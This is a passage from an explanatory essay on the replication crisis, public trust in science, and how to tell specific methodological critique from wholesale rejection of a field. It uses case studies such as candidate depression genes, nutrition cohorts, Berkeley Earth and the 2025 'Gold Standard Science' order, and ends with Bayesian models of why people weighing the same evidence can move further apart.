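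Researchers have used the replication projects to test how people respond to bad news about a field. Wingen and colleagues first asked 271 Americans recruited online to guess how many of the 100 studies in the 2015 psychology project had replicated. The average guess was 61, and people who guessed higher tended to trust psychologists more (r = 0.33).

They then told 269 other people that the number was 39, 61 or 83. Those who heard 39 trusted psychologists about half a standard deviation less than those who heard 83. A third experiment, with 297 people, gave almost the same result.

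This gap overstates how much bad news damages trust, because good news accounts for part of it. In the second experiment, trust was 0.22 standard deviations lower among people who heard 39, and 0.24 higher among people who heard 83, than among people who heard 61, the number that others had expected on average. Neither difference was statistically significant. Some loss of trust is also reasonable when a field's record turns out to be worse than people thought.

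People may draw conclusions about researchers' character that a replication rate doesn't support. Wingen and colleagues measured trust with statements such as "I trust the psychological science community to do what is right". They cite an experiment by Hendriks and colleagues in which people considered a researcher whose finding had failed to replicate less expert, less honest and less well-meaning. Bird's example of Professor S shows that a competent and honest researcher who tests unlikely ideas will have many findings that fail to replicate.

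Attempts to repair the damage had little success at first. Wingen and colleagues found that telling people psychologists had begun to preregister studies and share their data raised trust by only 0.11 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Blaming failed replications on hidden differences between studies did not help either, though people who heard this explanation trusted psychologists more than people who heard that questionable research practices were to blame. In a final experiment, even news that replication rates had recovered did not significantly restore trust. The experiments were too small to rule out modest benefits.

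Anvari and Lakens (2018) ran a larger experiment, with 1,129 people. Learning about the replication crisis lowered trust in past psychological research. Learning about the reforms as well did not restore that trust, and people who learned about both trusted future research less than those who learned only about the crisis. *No harm in being self-corrective* (2021) recounts three explanations that Anvari and Lakens considered. People may have been shocked that the reforms weren't already normal practice, thought the reforms too weak, or been put off by how the text about them was worded.

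Later results are more encouraging. *No harm in being self-corrective* found that researchers who criticized their own work and said they intended to reform it seemed more trustworthy. In another experiment, 390 people in Germany watched a video about the replication crisis, and about half saw a longer version that also explained the reforms in detail. On a seven-point scale, those who saw the longer version trusted researchers slightly more (5.2 compared with 5.0) and current findings slightly more (5.3 compared with 5.0), but they trusted findings from before the crisis much less (3.7 compared with 4.4).

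Those viewers distinguished between older and newer research instead of simply thinking better of psychology. Making that distinction is right if the reforms work, although the evidence that newer findings replicate better is still thin. Everyone in the experiment heard about the crisis, so the experiment can't show whether trust returned to its earlier level. The researchers also measured trust right after the video, and the effect may not have lasted.

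Changing how much people say they trust science may not change what they do. In surveys that Wingen and colleagues conducted in Germany early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people who trusted science more also reported taking more precautions. But *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* (2025) used brief interventions to change people's trust in scientists and found no sign that this changed their health intentions. Short experiments may shift only a passing feeling of trust, not the attitudes that guide behavior, which take years to form.

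## Methodological critique and wholesale rejection

Distrust of a field often begins with a sound objection to one of its studies. In a well-known psychology experiment, people who had their lucky charm with them did better at a word puzzle than people who didn't. The researchers reported averages of 45.84 and 30.56 words for two groups totaling 29 people. *How junk science persists in academia, news media, and social media*, a statistics blog post, quotes the psychologist Greg Francis, who could find no way of splitting 29 people that gives both averages, since each must be a whole number of words divided by a whole number of people.

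A commenter showed that the published averages were possible if the researchers cut off the extra decimals instead of rounding. If 13 people scored 596 words between them and 16 people scored 489, the averages are 45.846 and 30.5625. Someone replied that the arithmetic was right but that psychologists rarely cut off decimals when reporting numbers.

Another commenter wrote that the blog had taught them that their belief in almost any new psychology claim should stay at their prior. This dismisses the findings, because it assigns the evidence for them a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Nobody could answer this comment the way the other commenter answered Francis, because it contains nothing to check.

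### Four tests

Francis was making a *methodological critique*, while the commenter who would keep to the prior was close to *wholesale rejection*, which means refusing a field's findings because of the field they come from. Four questions help to tell them apart:

- Does the critic name a flaw?
- Does the critic say which findings the flaw affects?
- Does the critic say what result would answer the objection?
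- Does the critic apply the same standard to findings he or she likes?

Francis identified specific averages in one experiment as impossible. The original score sheets would show whether Francis is right. Anyone can check for impossible averages in any paper that reports averages of whole numbers.

An objection can pass all four tests and still be wrong. In *Scientific Gullibility*, Jussim, Stevens and colleagues criticize a 1999 paper from their own discipline, social psychology, that has been cited more than 3,000 times. The paper reported that women do worse at math when they fear confirming a stereotype. Its three experiments had p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.033. Jussim and colleagues calculate that if the true effect were 0.6 standard deviations, three p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 would turn up only 1.4% of the time. They wrongly conclude that the results are less probable if the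 effect is real than if it isn't.

Jussim and colleagues mistakenly compare the 1.4%, which is the probability of all three results together, with the p-values of single experiments. If there were no effect, each p-value would have a 4% chance of falling in that range, and all three would fall there about once in 16,000 tries. The results therefore favor a real effect over pure luck. They are still suspicious, because selective reporting tends to produce p-values just under 5%. Readers can find and correct the mistake because Jussim and colleagues gave their numbers.

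A critique can also cover a whole field. If every study in a discipline relied on the same flawed questionnaire, a critic who showed this would have identified an error that affects everything the discipline had published.

### The genetic fallacy

People commit the *genetic fallacy* when they judge a claim only by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemical theories, but rejecting the ring structure for that reason would mean ignoring the experiments that support it.

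Where a finding comes from can still be evidence about its reliability. In an essay on how money shapes research, Lucky cites a study in which 89% of industry-funded trials reached conclusions that favored the sponsor. Ioannidis remarked that we might as well stop paying for the trials, since knowing the sponsor is enough to know the result.

How strongly a favorable trial supports a product depends on how many of the products really were better. Suppose half were, and every trial of those favored the sponsor. For 89% of all trials to favor the sponsor, 78% of the trials of the other products must have done so too. A favorable conclusion is then only 1.3 times as likely for a better product as for the others (100% ÷ 78%). If 80% of the products were better, perhaps because companies pay mainly for trials they expect to win, the ratio could be 2.2. Either way, sponsorship is a reason to discount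 a favorable result, but it doesn't show that any particular trial is wrong.

A study's sponsor, like its field, matters less as a reader learns more about the study. Someone who has seen the preregistered plan, the data and an independent replication has already checked most of the ways funding could have affected the result.

Concluding that a finding is false because it comes from social psychology is the genetic fallacy. A reader can avoid this error by starting from the field's replication rate of about half and then examining the study.

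### Candidate genes for depression

According to twin studies, genes account for about 37% of the variation in risk of depression. From the 1990s on, researchers looked for the genes responsible by picking those with a plausible role in brain chemistry and checking whether depressed people carried particular variants more often. Their favorite candidate was a stretch of DNA that affects serotonin, the chemical messenger targeted by common antidepressants. By 2013, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a search for studies linking genes to depression returned more than 1,500 hits. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes, but few groups agreed with one another.

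When the early results failed to replicate, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues proposed in 2003 that the serotonin variant raises the risk of depression only in people who have been through stressful events. Their paper became one of the most cited in psychiatric genetics.

The main objection to this research was that its samples were too small. Genome-wide association studies, which test millions of variants across the genome rather than in a few chosen genes, had found only tiny effects. In one of the largest, the variant with the strongest signal changed the odds of depression by about 4%. Detecting an effect that small with 80% power takes about 34,100 people. The median study of how candidate genes interact with the environment had 345 participants.

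A study of 345 people has about a 6% chance of detecting such an effect and a 5% chance of a false positive. A significant result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, even if the researchers are completely honest. With as much bias as in the invented careless field (*u* = 0.28), the ratio falls to 1.02. Yet 96% of the new findings in this literature were significant, compared with 27% of attempts to replicate them.

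Border, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *No support for historical candidate gene or candidate gene-by-interaction hypotheses*, ran the test that the objection required. They identified the 18 genes most studied for depression and the most studied variant in 16 of them, then preregistered their main analysis. Their samples ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people. For each variant, they ran 8 tests of a direct link with depression and 32 tests of whether the link depended on hardship such as childhood trauma.

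There were 640 tests, and at a significance threshold of about 0.3%, chance alone should produce two positive results. Only one test was positive, for an effect so small that detecting it reliably would take more than 100,000 people. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely related to depression than other genes.

Other researchers objected that Border and colleagues had measured stress too crudely. But the same measures did detect an effect of stress, with childhood trauma raising the odds of depression by about 66%. In their reply, *Measurement Error Cannot Account for Failed Replications of Historic Candidate Gene-by-Environment Hypotheses* (2019), Border, Johnson, Evans and Keller simulated questionnaires that captured only 16% of the variation in what they were meant to measure. Even with such questionnaires, their original study would have had more than 90% power to detect an interaction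 that was modest by the standards of the earlier literature.

They also described how the hypothesis had changed after each failure. The variants were supposed to affect everyone in the 1990s, and people under stress in the 2000s. By 2019, defenders suggested that different kinds of stress have opposite effects and that the existing large samples couldn't test this properly. People who defend a finding can also fail to say what result would change their minds.

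Border and colleagues also tested the newer genome-wide method against the standard that candidate genes had failed to meet. They took the 16 strongest results from a genome-wide study and looked for them in separate data. Because the effects were so small, they expected between two and seven to reach significance. Three did, so the genome-wide results met the standard.

It was therefore right to discard most of a literature of more than a thousand papers, because the studies were designed with samples too small to detect effects of a realistic size. Their likelihood ratios were close to 1, so a link between each gene and depression is about as plausible as it was before anyone studied it. One of the 18 genes, *DRD2*, was linked to depression in one of the two large datasets but not in the other.

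Matthew Keller, the study's senior researcher, is himself a professor of psychology and neuroscience. In University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019), he stressed that depression is heritable, but through a great many variants, each with a minuscule effect. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* reports that genome-wide studies have since linked dozens to hundreds of places in the genome to depression. Someone who rejected psychiatric genetics in 2005 would have been right about the candidate genes but would have missed these later findings.

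### Nutritional epidemiology

Nutritional epidemiologists mostly run cohort studies, in which they ask large numbers of people what they eat, follow them for years, and compare who gets sick. Ioannidis argued in *The Challenge of Reforming Nutritional Epidemiologic Research* (2018) that the field needed "radical reform". He calculated that if its published associations were causal and lasted a lifetime, eating 12 hazelnuts a day would add 12 years to a person's life, and eating an egg a day would take away 6.

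Ioannidis blamed this on specific problems. People who eat nuts also differ in the rest of their diet, their income and their habits, and statistical adjustment can't remove all these differences. Almost every food is correlated with every other, so if one food affects health, many others will seem to. Researchers can also choose which of the many associations to publish. He wanted them to open their data to independent analysts and to report results together for all the foods they had measured.

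Defenders had already answered similar criticism. Satija, Yu, Willett and Hu (2015), in *Understanding Nutritional Epidemiology and Its Role in Policy*, pointed out that trials have serious problems too, since few people will stick to an assigned diet for the decades that heart disease or cancer can take to develop. Epidemiologists also check their questionnaires against detailed food diaries and blood tests, so they know roughly how large the errors are. The defenders' best example is trans fat. Cohort studies linked it to heart disease, short trials showed that it worsens cholesterol levels, and US regulators moved to ban its main source in 2015.

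Researchers can test the field's reliability by comparing cohort studies with randomized trials on the same question. Schwingshackl and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2021) made this comparison for 97 pairs, each consisting of a diet or nutrient and a health outcome. For outcomes that people either have or don't have, such as a heart attack, they divided the risk ratio from the trials by the one from the cohorts. If a food is associated with a 10% lower risk in cohorts (a risk ratio of 0.90) and a 2% lower risk in trials (0.98), the result is 1.09. Stadelmaier and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with 82 pairs.

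| Comparison | Average ratio | 95% confidence interval | Range expected for a new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwingshackl and colleagues, 2021 | 1.09 | 1.04–1.14 | 0.81–1.46 |
| Stadelmaier and colleagues, 2024 | 1.04 | 0.99–1.10 | 0.77–1.41 |

Defenders can point to the averages, which are close to 1, while critics can point to the last column. By the 2021 figures, if a cohort study finds that a food cuts risk by 10%, a trial could plausibly find anything from a 27% reduction to a 31% increase. Errors in opposite directions also cancel out in the average. Since most effects of diet are small, two methods can agree closely on average even if neither is good at telling a helpful food from a useless one.

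Schwingshackl and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to pairs in which the trial and the cohort study measured different things, typically a vitamin pill in the trial and vitamin levels in diet or blood in the cohort. People who ate more beta-carotene, for example, had less lung cancer, but when researchers gave it as a supplement to Finnish smokers, lung cancer rose by 18%. Where the trials and cohorts studied the same kind of intake, their estimates were similar. This supports using the cohort studies as evidence about food, but counts against using them to sell supplements.

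An earlier comparison, *Deming, Data and Observational Studies* (Young and Karr, 2011), made the field look far worse. It examined 52 claims from observational studies, many about vitamins, that researchers had later tested in randomized trials. The trials confirmed none of the claims, and for five they found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The two comparisons differ partly because they measure agreement differently. A cohort estimate of 0.90 and a trial estimate of 0.98 agree closely by Schwingshackl's method, but count as a failure by Young and Karr's if the trial result is not significant.

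The choice of analysis is also a problem. Wang, Zeraatkar and colleagues (2024) analyzed one US dataset on red meat and death rates in 1,208 defensible ways. Only 48 were statistically significant, and 40 of those linked red meat to lower mortality. A researcher who ran one of these analyses could have published a finding in either direction.

Ioannidis's critique holds up well on the four tests. He named flaws that anyone can look for and said what researchers should do about them. His critique is weakest at identifying which findings the flaws affect, because he asked for reform of the whole field even though the evidence on trans fat is much stronger than the evidence on hazelnuts. The later comparisons support heavily discounting a single cohort finding, especially if the effect is small and no trial has tested it, but they don't support Vladimir_M's verdict that nutrition research is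 mostly nonsense.

### The temperature record

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted the standard records of global warming. Cities are warmer than the countryside, so thermometers in growing cities might show warming unrelated to the climate. Volunteers organized by the blogger Anthony Watts had found many American weather stations next to parking lots and air conditioners. The existing analyses also used only a fraction of the world's stations, and the scientists adjusted the data for changes in equipment and location. Muller worried that these choices had biased the results.

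In 2010 he and his daughter Elizabeth founded Berkeley Earth to find out. Its funders included a foundation run by Charles Koch, whose fortune comes partly from oil. The team developed a statistical method that could use short and broken records, which let them include about 39,000 stations, compared with about 7,000 in the main existing archive. When a record jumped suddenly, as it might after someone moved a thermometer, they split it there and treated the pieces as separate stations.

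Muller's team then tested each suspicion. To look for an urban effect, they compared the warming trend at all stations with that at more than 15,000 stations far from any built-up area. Since 1950, the full set had warmed 0.10°C per century less than the rural set, with a margin of error of 0.24°C. Badly placed American stations showed about the same warming as well-placed ones. Overall, land temperatures had risen by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, close to the earlier estimates. Muller announced in the *New York Times* in 2012 that he was a converted skeptic.

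His suspicions were wrong, but his objection was still a critique. He named the possible flaws and the records they would affect, and each flaw, if real, would have shown up in the data. If cities had caused the warming, for example, rural stations would have shown less of it. He also accepted the answer when it went against him. By contrast, Watts objected to the Berkeley Earth results when they came out in October 2011, though he had written that March that he would accept whatever the team found, even if it proved him wrong. He objected that the team had announced the results before peer review and had analyzed 60 years of data, while his own work covered 30. Both objections were specific, but he raised them only after the results went against him.

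The record is more credible now than if nobody had doubted it, because Muller's tests could have exposed these flaws and did not. But Berkeley Earth used many of the same thermometer readings as the earlier groups, so it couldn't detect an error common to all of them. Ocean buoys and satellites provide a better check for such an error.

Anyone who rejected the project in advance because of Koch's money would have committed the genetic fallacy and missed a result that the funder had little reason to want.

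### Tobacco and the demand for more proof

In the 1950s, the statistician Ronald Fisher, a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, suggested that a gene might cause people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. His funding was a reason for caution, but his objection was specific and deserved an answer, which Jerome Cornfield and colleagues gave in 1959.

Smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as nonsmokers. If smoking were harmless and only people with a certain gene got the disease, the gene would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. If 10% of nonsmokers carried it, 90% of smokers would have to, and if 12% of nonsmokers did, the required share of smokers would be over 100%. If people without the gene sometimes got lung cancer too, the difference would have to be even greater. Nobody had found a gene anywhere near that closely tied to smoking.

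Cigarette companies kept asking for more proof that smoking was harmful. In 1969, an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo, "Doubt is our product." By then, the companies were asking for more research to keep the question open, so no result could have satisfied them.

Later versions sounded more like scientific reform. Ong and Glantz (2001), in *Constructing "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology"*, used internal documents to show how Philip Morris promoted standards of "good epidemiology" in the 1990s, including a proposal to disregard any association that less than doubled a risk. Weak associations do deserve suspicion, as the hazelnut example shows, but this rule would dismiss even large, careful studies of secondhand smoke, which raises a nonsmoker's risk of lung cancer by only about 20% to 30%.

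### "Restoring Gold Standard Science"

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that cites a "reproducibility crisis" as one of its reasons. It requires federal science to be reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, collaborative, skeptical of its own assumptions, built around falsifiable hypotheses, subject to unbiased peer review, accepting of negative results, and free of conflicts of interest.

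Government employees must also weigh each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance, and agencies must publish the data and models behind influential decisions. Each agency head chooses a political appointee to oversee the handling of alleged violations. That person may consult scientists but doesn't have to. Agencies may not use any other process unless the law requires it. National security agencies are exempt unless their heads decide otherwise.

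None of the order's three examples of misused science is a failed replication. In one, the National Marine Fisheries Service restricted lobster fishing based on a worst-case projection for right whales that it believed was "very likely" wrong, and a court overturned the agency's opinion. This complaint easily passes the four tests. It identifies the flaw and the decision that flaw affected, a more realistic projection would have resolved it, and the order forbids all agencies to rely on very unlikely scenarios without good reason.

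Reproducibility is harder to apply because the order doesn't define it. NIH's *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025) defines it as testing a hypothesis by several methods and getting consistent answers. The Center for Open Science defines it as getting the same result from the same data and analysis. A study could meet either standard and fail the other, which gives officials room to choose between them.

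#### Defenders and critics

The National Association of Scholars, a conservative group that has campaigned for such rules since 2018, welcomed the order in *NAS Endorses "Restoring Gold Standard Science" Executive Order*. The group has published reports on how irreproducible research influenced policy in four areas, including nutritional epidemiology and implicit bias, which makes its criticism more specific than most complaints about science. But the endorsement also accuses "activist bureaucrats" of deliberately commissioning false positives and gives no example that anyone could check. The group accepts an exemption for military research for now, but wants to extend the rules there eventually.

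Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, defended the order in *Science* as a restatement of established principles. According to *Ruse or Reform?* (Taylor, 2025), he accused critics of caring more about their preferred policies than about rigor but did not directly answer their objection to the enforcement process. That objection would need an answer even if he was right about their motives.

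That objection came partly from people who had spent years exposing failed replications. Brian Nosek told the Star Tribune, in *Why Trump’s push for ‘gold-standard science’ has researchers alarmed*, that he would be delighted if he read only the section listing the nine principles. His Center for Open Science argued in its *COS Statement on “Restoring Gold Standard Science” Executive Order* (2025) that hardly any single study meets all nine, while nonscientific information doesn't have to meet any standard, so officials could set aside good evidence and act on ideology. The Center also objected to letting political appointees judge research.

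This critique identifies the clauses that cause the problem and does not object to those its authors support. Giving independent scientists the final say over alleged violations would address much of the critique. However, it overstates one point. The order directs employees to weigh evidence by its quality, so a flawed study can still carry some weight, though how much protection this gives depends on who applies the rule.

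Some critics claimed more than the order's text supports. Wysession, Beal and colleagues wrote in *The Executive Order “Restoring Gold Standard Science” is Dangerous for America* that the order replaces the scientists who lead government scientific organizations with political appointees. The order does give appointees a serious power, control over how violations are handled, but it doesn't replace the heads of those organizations.

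Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, thought it logical to worry that the administration would misuse the order. He also blamed scientists for making themselves an easy target by responding slowly and defensively to errors and misconduct.

#### How agencies have applied it

The best evidence about these worries is what agencies have done since. Gehrke and Pacenza (2026) collected cases in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression*, written for a group that monitors government websites. In June 2025, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration shut down climate.gov, its main site explaining climate science to the public, and redirected visitors with a notice citing the order. Scientists had no stated flaw to correct because, according to Gehrke and Pacenza, the administration never said what was wrong with the site.

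In November 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its page on autism to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim", because studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines contribute. No study can rule out every possible effect, only show that any effect must be smaller than some amount. For example, Andersson and colleagues (2025) followed 1.2 million Danish children and found that those who had received more aluminum from early vaccines were no more likely to develop autism or similar conditions. Even after ten more such studies, it would still be true that studies had not ruled out the possibility. By the same standard, the CDC could not say that a food or medicine does not cause autism.

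Gehrke and Pacenza describe a double standard on formaldehyde at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Officials used peer reviewers' comments on the existing risk assessment to justify a new calculation, then said the new calculation didn't need peer review.

Gehrke and Pacenza's complaint about ethylene oxide, an industrial gas that causes cancer, is weaker. The EPA proposed looser limits in March 2026, calling the older evidence outdated. They reply that industry consultants conducted the newer, more reassuring studies with industry money. That is a good reason to discount the studies, but it doesn't show that they contain errors. Their better argument is that many other recent studies still find the gas carcinogenic.

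The Energy Department's report on climate change contrasts with Berkeley Earth. The Wildlife Society's *Judge order creates obstacle for Trump's climate agenda* (2026) describes how the department privately chose a small group of like-minded scientists to challenge the consensus. It kept the group secret until the day the EPA used their report to propose repealing its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. In January 2026, a federal judge ruled that the group had broken the law on open meetings, public records and balanced membership. The ruling didn't decide whether the report's scientific objections were right. But the administration had not held its own scientists to the transparency and unbiased review it demands of others. *As Doctors See the Costs of Climate Change* (Knoblauch, 2026) reports that the administration had repealed the finding by March.

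The EPA's own account, *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026), is more favorable. It covers August 2025 to January 2026 and lists 11 activities, such as renewing advisory committee charters and updating laboratory standards. The agency says it follows the nine principles in all its scientific work, although it is still developing ways to measure whether its efforts are effective. It even credits a preliminary plan for studying fluoride with advancing all nine principles, including the acceptance of negative results, although the assessment has not yet produced any results.

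Neither list shows how the order usually works, because critics chose one and the agency chose the other. The critics' cases do show that officials have used the order to remove research or cast doubt on it without saying what would satisfy them.

The EPA has also replaced its independent research office with a smaller one under the agency's politically appointed head. Gehrke and Pacenza quote an internal memo requiring that the new office's projects "be supported by appropriate political leadership". In June 2026, the White House budget office was taking comments on a rule that they say would let political appointees reject science that doesn't fit the administration's priorities. An official with that power could reject a study without naming any flaw in it.

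## Weighing evidence when researchers trust a field to different degrees

Two people can read the same study, reason correctly about it, and disagree more than before. They have only somebody's report of a result, so how far they should change their minds depends on how reliable they think that person is. E. T. Jaynes illustrated this with a television announcement.

### Mr N and the unsafe drug

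Mr N announces on television that a commonly used drug is unsafe. Three people are watching. Before the announcement, A and C thought the drug was 90% likely to be safe, while B thought it was 10% likely. All three are certain that Mr N would make this announcement if the drug were unsafe, but they disagree about how likely he would be to make it if the drug were safe. A trusts him and puts that chance at 1%. B puts it at 30%, and C, who thinks Mr N will say anything for publicity, puts it at 99%.

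Jaynes measured belief in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. Even odds are 0 decibels, 10 to 1 is 10, and 1 to 10 is −10. On this scale, people add evidence to their prior instead of multiplying by a likelihood ratio. For A, the announcement is 100 times as likely if the drug is unsafe as if it is safe, so A's belief in its safety falls by 20 decibels. XYZ Homework's *Statistical Inference for Everyone* writes out the calculation in probabilities.

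| Viewer | Chance of a false alarm | Belief that the drug is safe | Decibels before | Shift | Decibels after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 90% → 8% | 9.5 | −20.0 | −10.5 |
| B | 30% | 10% → 3% | −9.5 | −5.2 | −14.8 |
| C | 99% | 90% → 90% | 9.5 | −0.04 | 9.5 |

A and B converge, from 80 percentage points apart to 5. A and C start in complete agreement and end 82 points apart, because one of them trusts Mr N and the other doesn't. B and C also diverge, from 19 decibels apart to 24, even though both move in the same direction.

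If Mr N repeated himself, C would still hardly react. To settle their dispute, A and C need evidence about Mr N, such as how many of his past alarms were right. Readers of the gratitude study can differ in the same way. Someone who thinks psychologists report their results without bias should raise the odds of the claim by about 13 decibels, while someone who assumes they are as biased as researchers in the invented careless field should raise them by about 5.

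Jaynes thought scientists usually reach agreement because they trust one another's honesty and care, while political disputes drag on because people trust nobody who talks about politics. He wrote that an experiment turns out to be wrong only about once in a decade. About half of the papers in SCORE failed to replicate, so social scientists can't assume that kind of reliability, and they have more in common with Mr N's audience than Jaynes supposed.

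### Moving in opposite directions

All three viewers became at least slightly more worried about the drug. Psychologists have often treated two opponents as irrational when the same evidence makes both more confident. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that correct reasoning can produce this result.

One of their examples is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so Alice concludes that Smith is the better player and Bob concludes that Jones is.

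In another example, two doctors disagree about which of two diseases a patient has, and a test then shows high cholesterol. Suppose both know that this result is 90% likely if the patient has disease 1 and low blood sugar, or disease 2 and high blood sugar, and 10% likely otherwise. Dr. A thinks the patient's blood sugar is probably low (80%), and Dr. B thinks it is probably high (80%). For Dr. A, the probability of the test result is

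0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% with disease 1

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% with disease 2.

That is a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 in favor of disease 1. For Dr. B the two figures are reversed, so the same result favors disease 2 by the same ratio. If Dr. A began 60% confident in disease 1 and Dr. B 40%, they end at 81% and 19%. They agree completely about how the test works, and a blood sugar reading would bring their conclusions much closer together.

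If two people agree on how probable the data are under each hypothesis, the data must shift their beliefs in the same direction, whatever their priors. Their beliefs can shift in opposite directions only if they disagree about some other factor that affects the data separately from the hypothesis, as blood sugar does. Such a factor can also make opposing beliefs converge, so Jern and colleagues reject the conventional view that only convergence can be rational.

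They applied this to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of what they already believed. Jern and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed that researchers tend to find what they expect, and that most researchers disagreed with them.

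Suppose a supporter of the death penalty is sure that most researchers oppose it. The supporter might expect a study to find deterrence 50% of the time if deterrence is real and 10% of the time if it isn't, a ratio of 5. The second figure is low because biased researchers would rarely report deterrence by mistake. The chances of a study finding no deterrence are then 50% and 90%, a ratio of 0.56. Seeing one study of each kind multiplies the supporter's odds by 2.8, which raises their belief in deterrence from 70% to 87%. After the same two studies, an opponent who is equally sure that most researchers favor the death penalty goes from 30% to 13%.

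An experiment by Jern and colleagues suggested that people tend to change their beliefs in the directions the analysis predicts. But someone could justify almost any pair of reactions by choosing a suitable hidden factor. To show that the people in the 1979 experiment were reasonable, researchers would need to know what those people thought of criminologists and whether they had good reasons for that opinion.

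### Unlimited data without agreement

More evidence may not end such disagreements. The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that people who reason by Bayes' rule, and do not rule out the truth beforehand, will learn it from enough informative data, so two people who see the same data should come to agree. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, showed that this conclusion depends on both people knowing how informative the data are.

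Shared error provides a simple example. Two readers each give the gratitude hypothesis a 10% chance. One thinks there is a 1% chance that the writing task produces positive results whether or not the hypothesis is true, and the other thinks the chance is 20%. Both believe that a sound version of the experiment would never miss a real effect. If every study comes out positive, the first reader's belief approaches 92% and the second reader's approaches 36%, and more studies won't bring them closer. Both now expect the next study to be positive too, so they disagree only about gratitude.

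A 20% chance that a method is broken is a serious doubt, but Acemoglu and colleagues proved that even people who are almost certain how to read the data aren't guaranteed to almost agree. In a version of their example, Ann expects 70% of studies to be positive if gratitude increases generosity and 30% if it doesn't, give or take one percentage point. Ben expects 75% and 25%, with the same margin. Each also allows a 1% chance that the share of positive studies could be anything, regardless of whether the hypothesis is true. Ann starts out giving the hypothesis a one-third chance of being true, and Ben gives it two-thirds.

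| Share of positive studies | Ann's final belief | Ben's final belief |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | nearly 100% | 67% |
| 75% | 33% | nearly 100% |
| 60% | 33% | 67% |

If the share settles at 70%, Ann concludes that the studies are informative, while Ben decides that they are uninformative and returns to his prior. At 75% the reverse happens, and at 60% neither learns anything. With these priors, their final beliefs always differ by at least about a third. Before seeing any data, each is almost certain that they will learn the truth and the other won't.

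Ben seems unreasonable here, since 70% is much closer to what he expected from a true hypothesis than from a false one. Acemoglu and colleagues show that whether such disagreement lasts depends largely on how quickly the probabilities people assign fall off as the data depart from their expectations. Agreement returns as uncertainty shrinks if the probabilities fall off as fast as in a normal distribution, but large disagreements can remain if they fall off more slowly, as in distributions that give extreme values more probability.

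Surprising data sometimes warrants suspicion. A university president who hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work will be impressed by a candidate with three papers in it, and more impressed by one with five. If the candidate had 2,000, the president would start to doubt what they had heard about the journal.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) found in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* that seeing the same data can even push two people's beliefs further apart. They mention the dispute over whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, in which people who believed it did presumably considered inspectors' contrary reports biased.

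These results assume infinite data, which research on gratitude will never have. The 2016 paper also reports that when uncertainty is small enough, the two people's beliefs come very close together and stay close for a long time before separating. In practice, Ann and Ben might agree for their whole careers. The results undermine the claim that more studies *must* settle a dispute, but they don't show that more studies usually fail to.

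### Discounting people who disagree

In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) considered scientists who trust one another's evidence less the more they disagree. Their example is Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. Some patients stay ill after a short course of antibiotics. One group of physicians thinks the infection persists and prescribes antibiotics for much longer, citing studies in which monkeys still tested positive after intensive treatment. Most physicians think these patients have lasting damage or another illness, and cite randomized trials in which long treatment did not help. Both groups want to help the patients and can read the same papers. But the physicians who reject long treatment regard the others as quacks, and are themselves accused of serving insurance companies.

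In the model, up to 20 scientists choose between two treatments. The scientists know that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, but they don't know whether it is better or worse than A. Those who think B is probably better try it on some patients and share their results with everyone. The others use A and learn nothing new from it. If all the scientists trust one another, they always reach a consensus, usually the correct one.

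O'Connor and Weatherall then made trust depend on *d*, the difference between two scientists' beliefs, and on *m*, a number that sets how quickly trust declines. A scientist who hears of a result *E* from a colleague regards it as real with probability

1 − min(1, *d* × *m*) × (1 − P(*E*)),

where P(*E*) is how probable the scientist thought *E* was before hearing the report. If the two agree exactly, this equals 1 and the scientist accepts the result in full. Once *d* × *m* reaches 1, the report makes *E* no more believable than before, so the scientist ignores it.

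Suppose *m* is 2, one scientist is 60% confident that treatment B is better, and another is 30% confident. The first tries B on ten patients and it works for seven. If B works 60% of the time when it is the better treatment and 40% when it is the worse one, the first scientist's confidence rises to 88%. The second would rise to 68% with full trust in the report, but discounts it and rises only to 45%. Both have moved toward the truth, but the gap has grown from 30 points to 43, so the second scientist will trust the next report less. If the gap reaches 50 points, the first scientist's reports will no longer change the second's belief.

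Across all the settings that O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 40% of the simulated communities reached a true consensus and 10% a false one, while 50% split permanently. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, because the figures depend on the settings chosen. The more reliable result is that stronger mistrust causes more splits and leaves more scientists with the false belief. With milder mistrust (*m* at 1), a community always agrees in the end but takes two or three times as long.

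In a second version, scientists treat reports from distant colleagues as evidence for the opposite conclusion. Communities then split slightly more often, and more of their members usually end up wrong.

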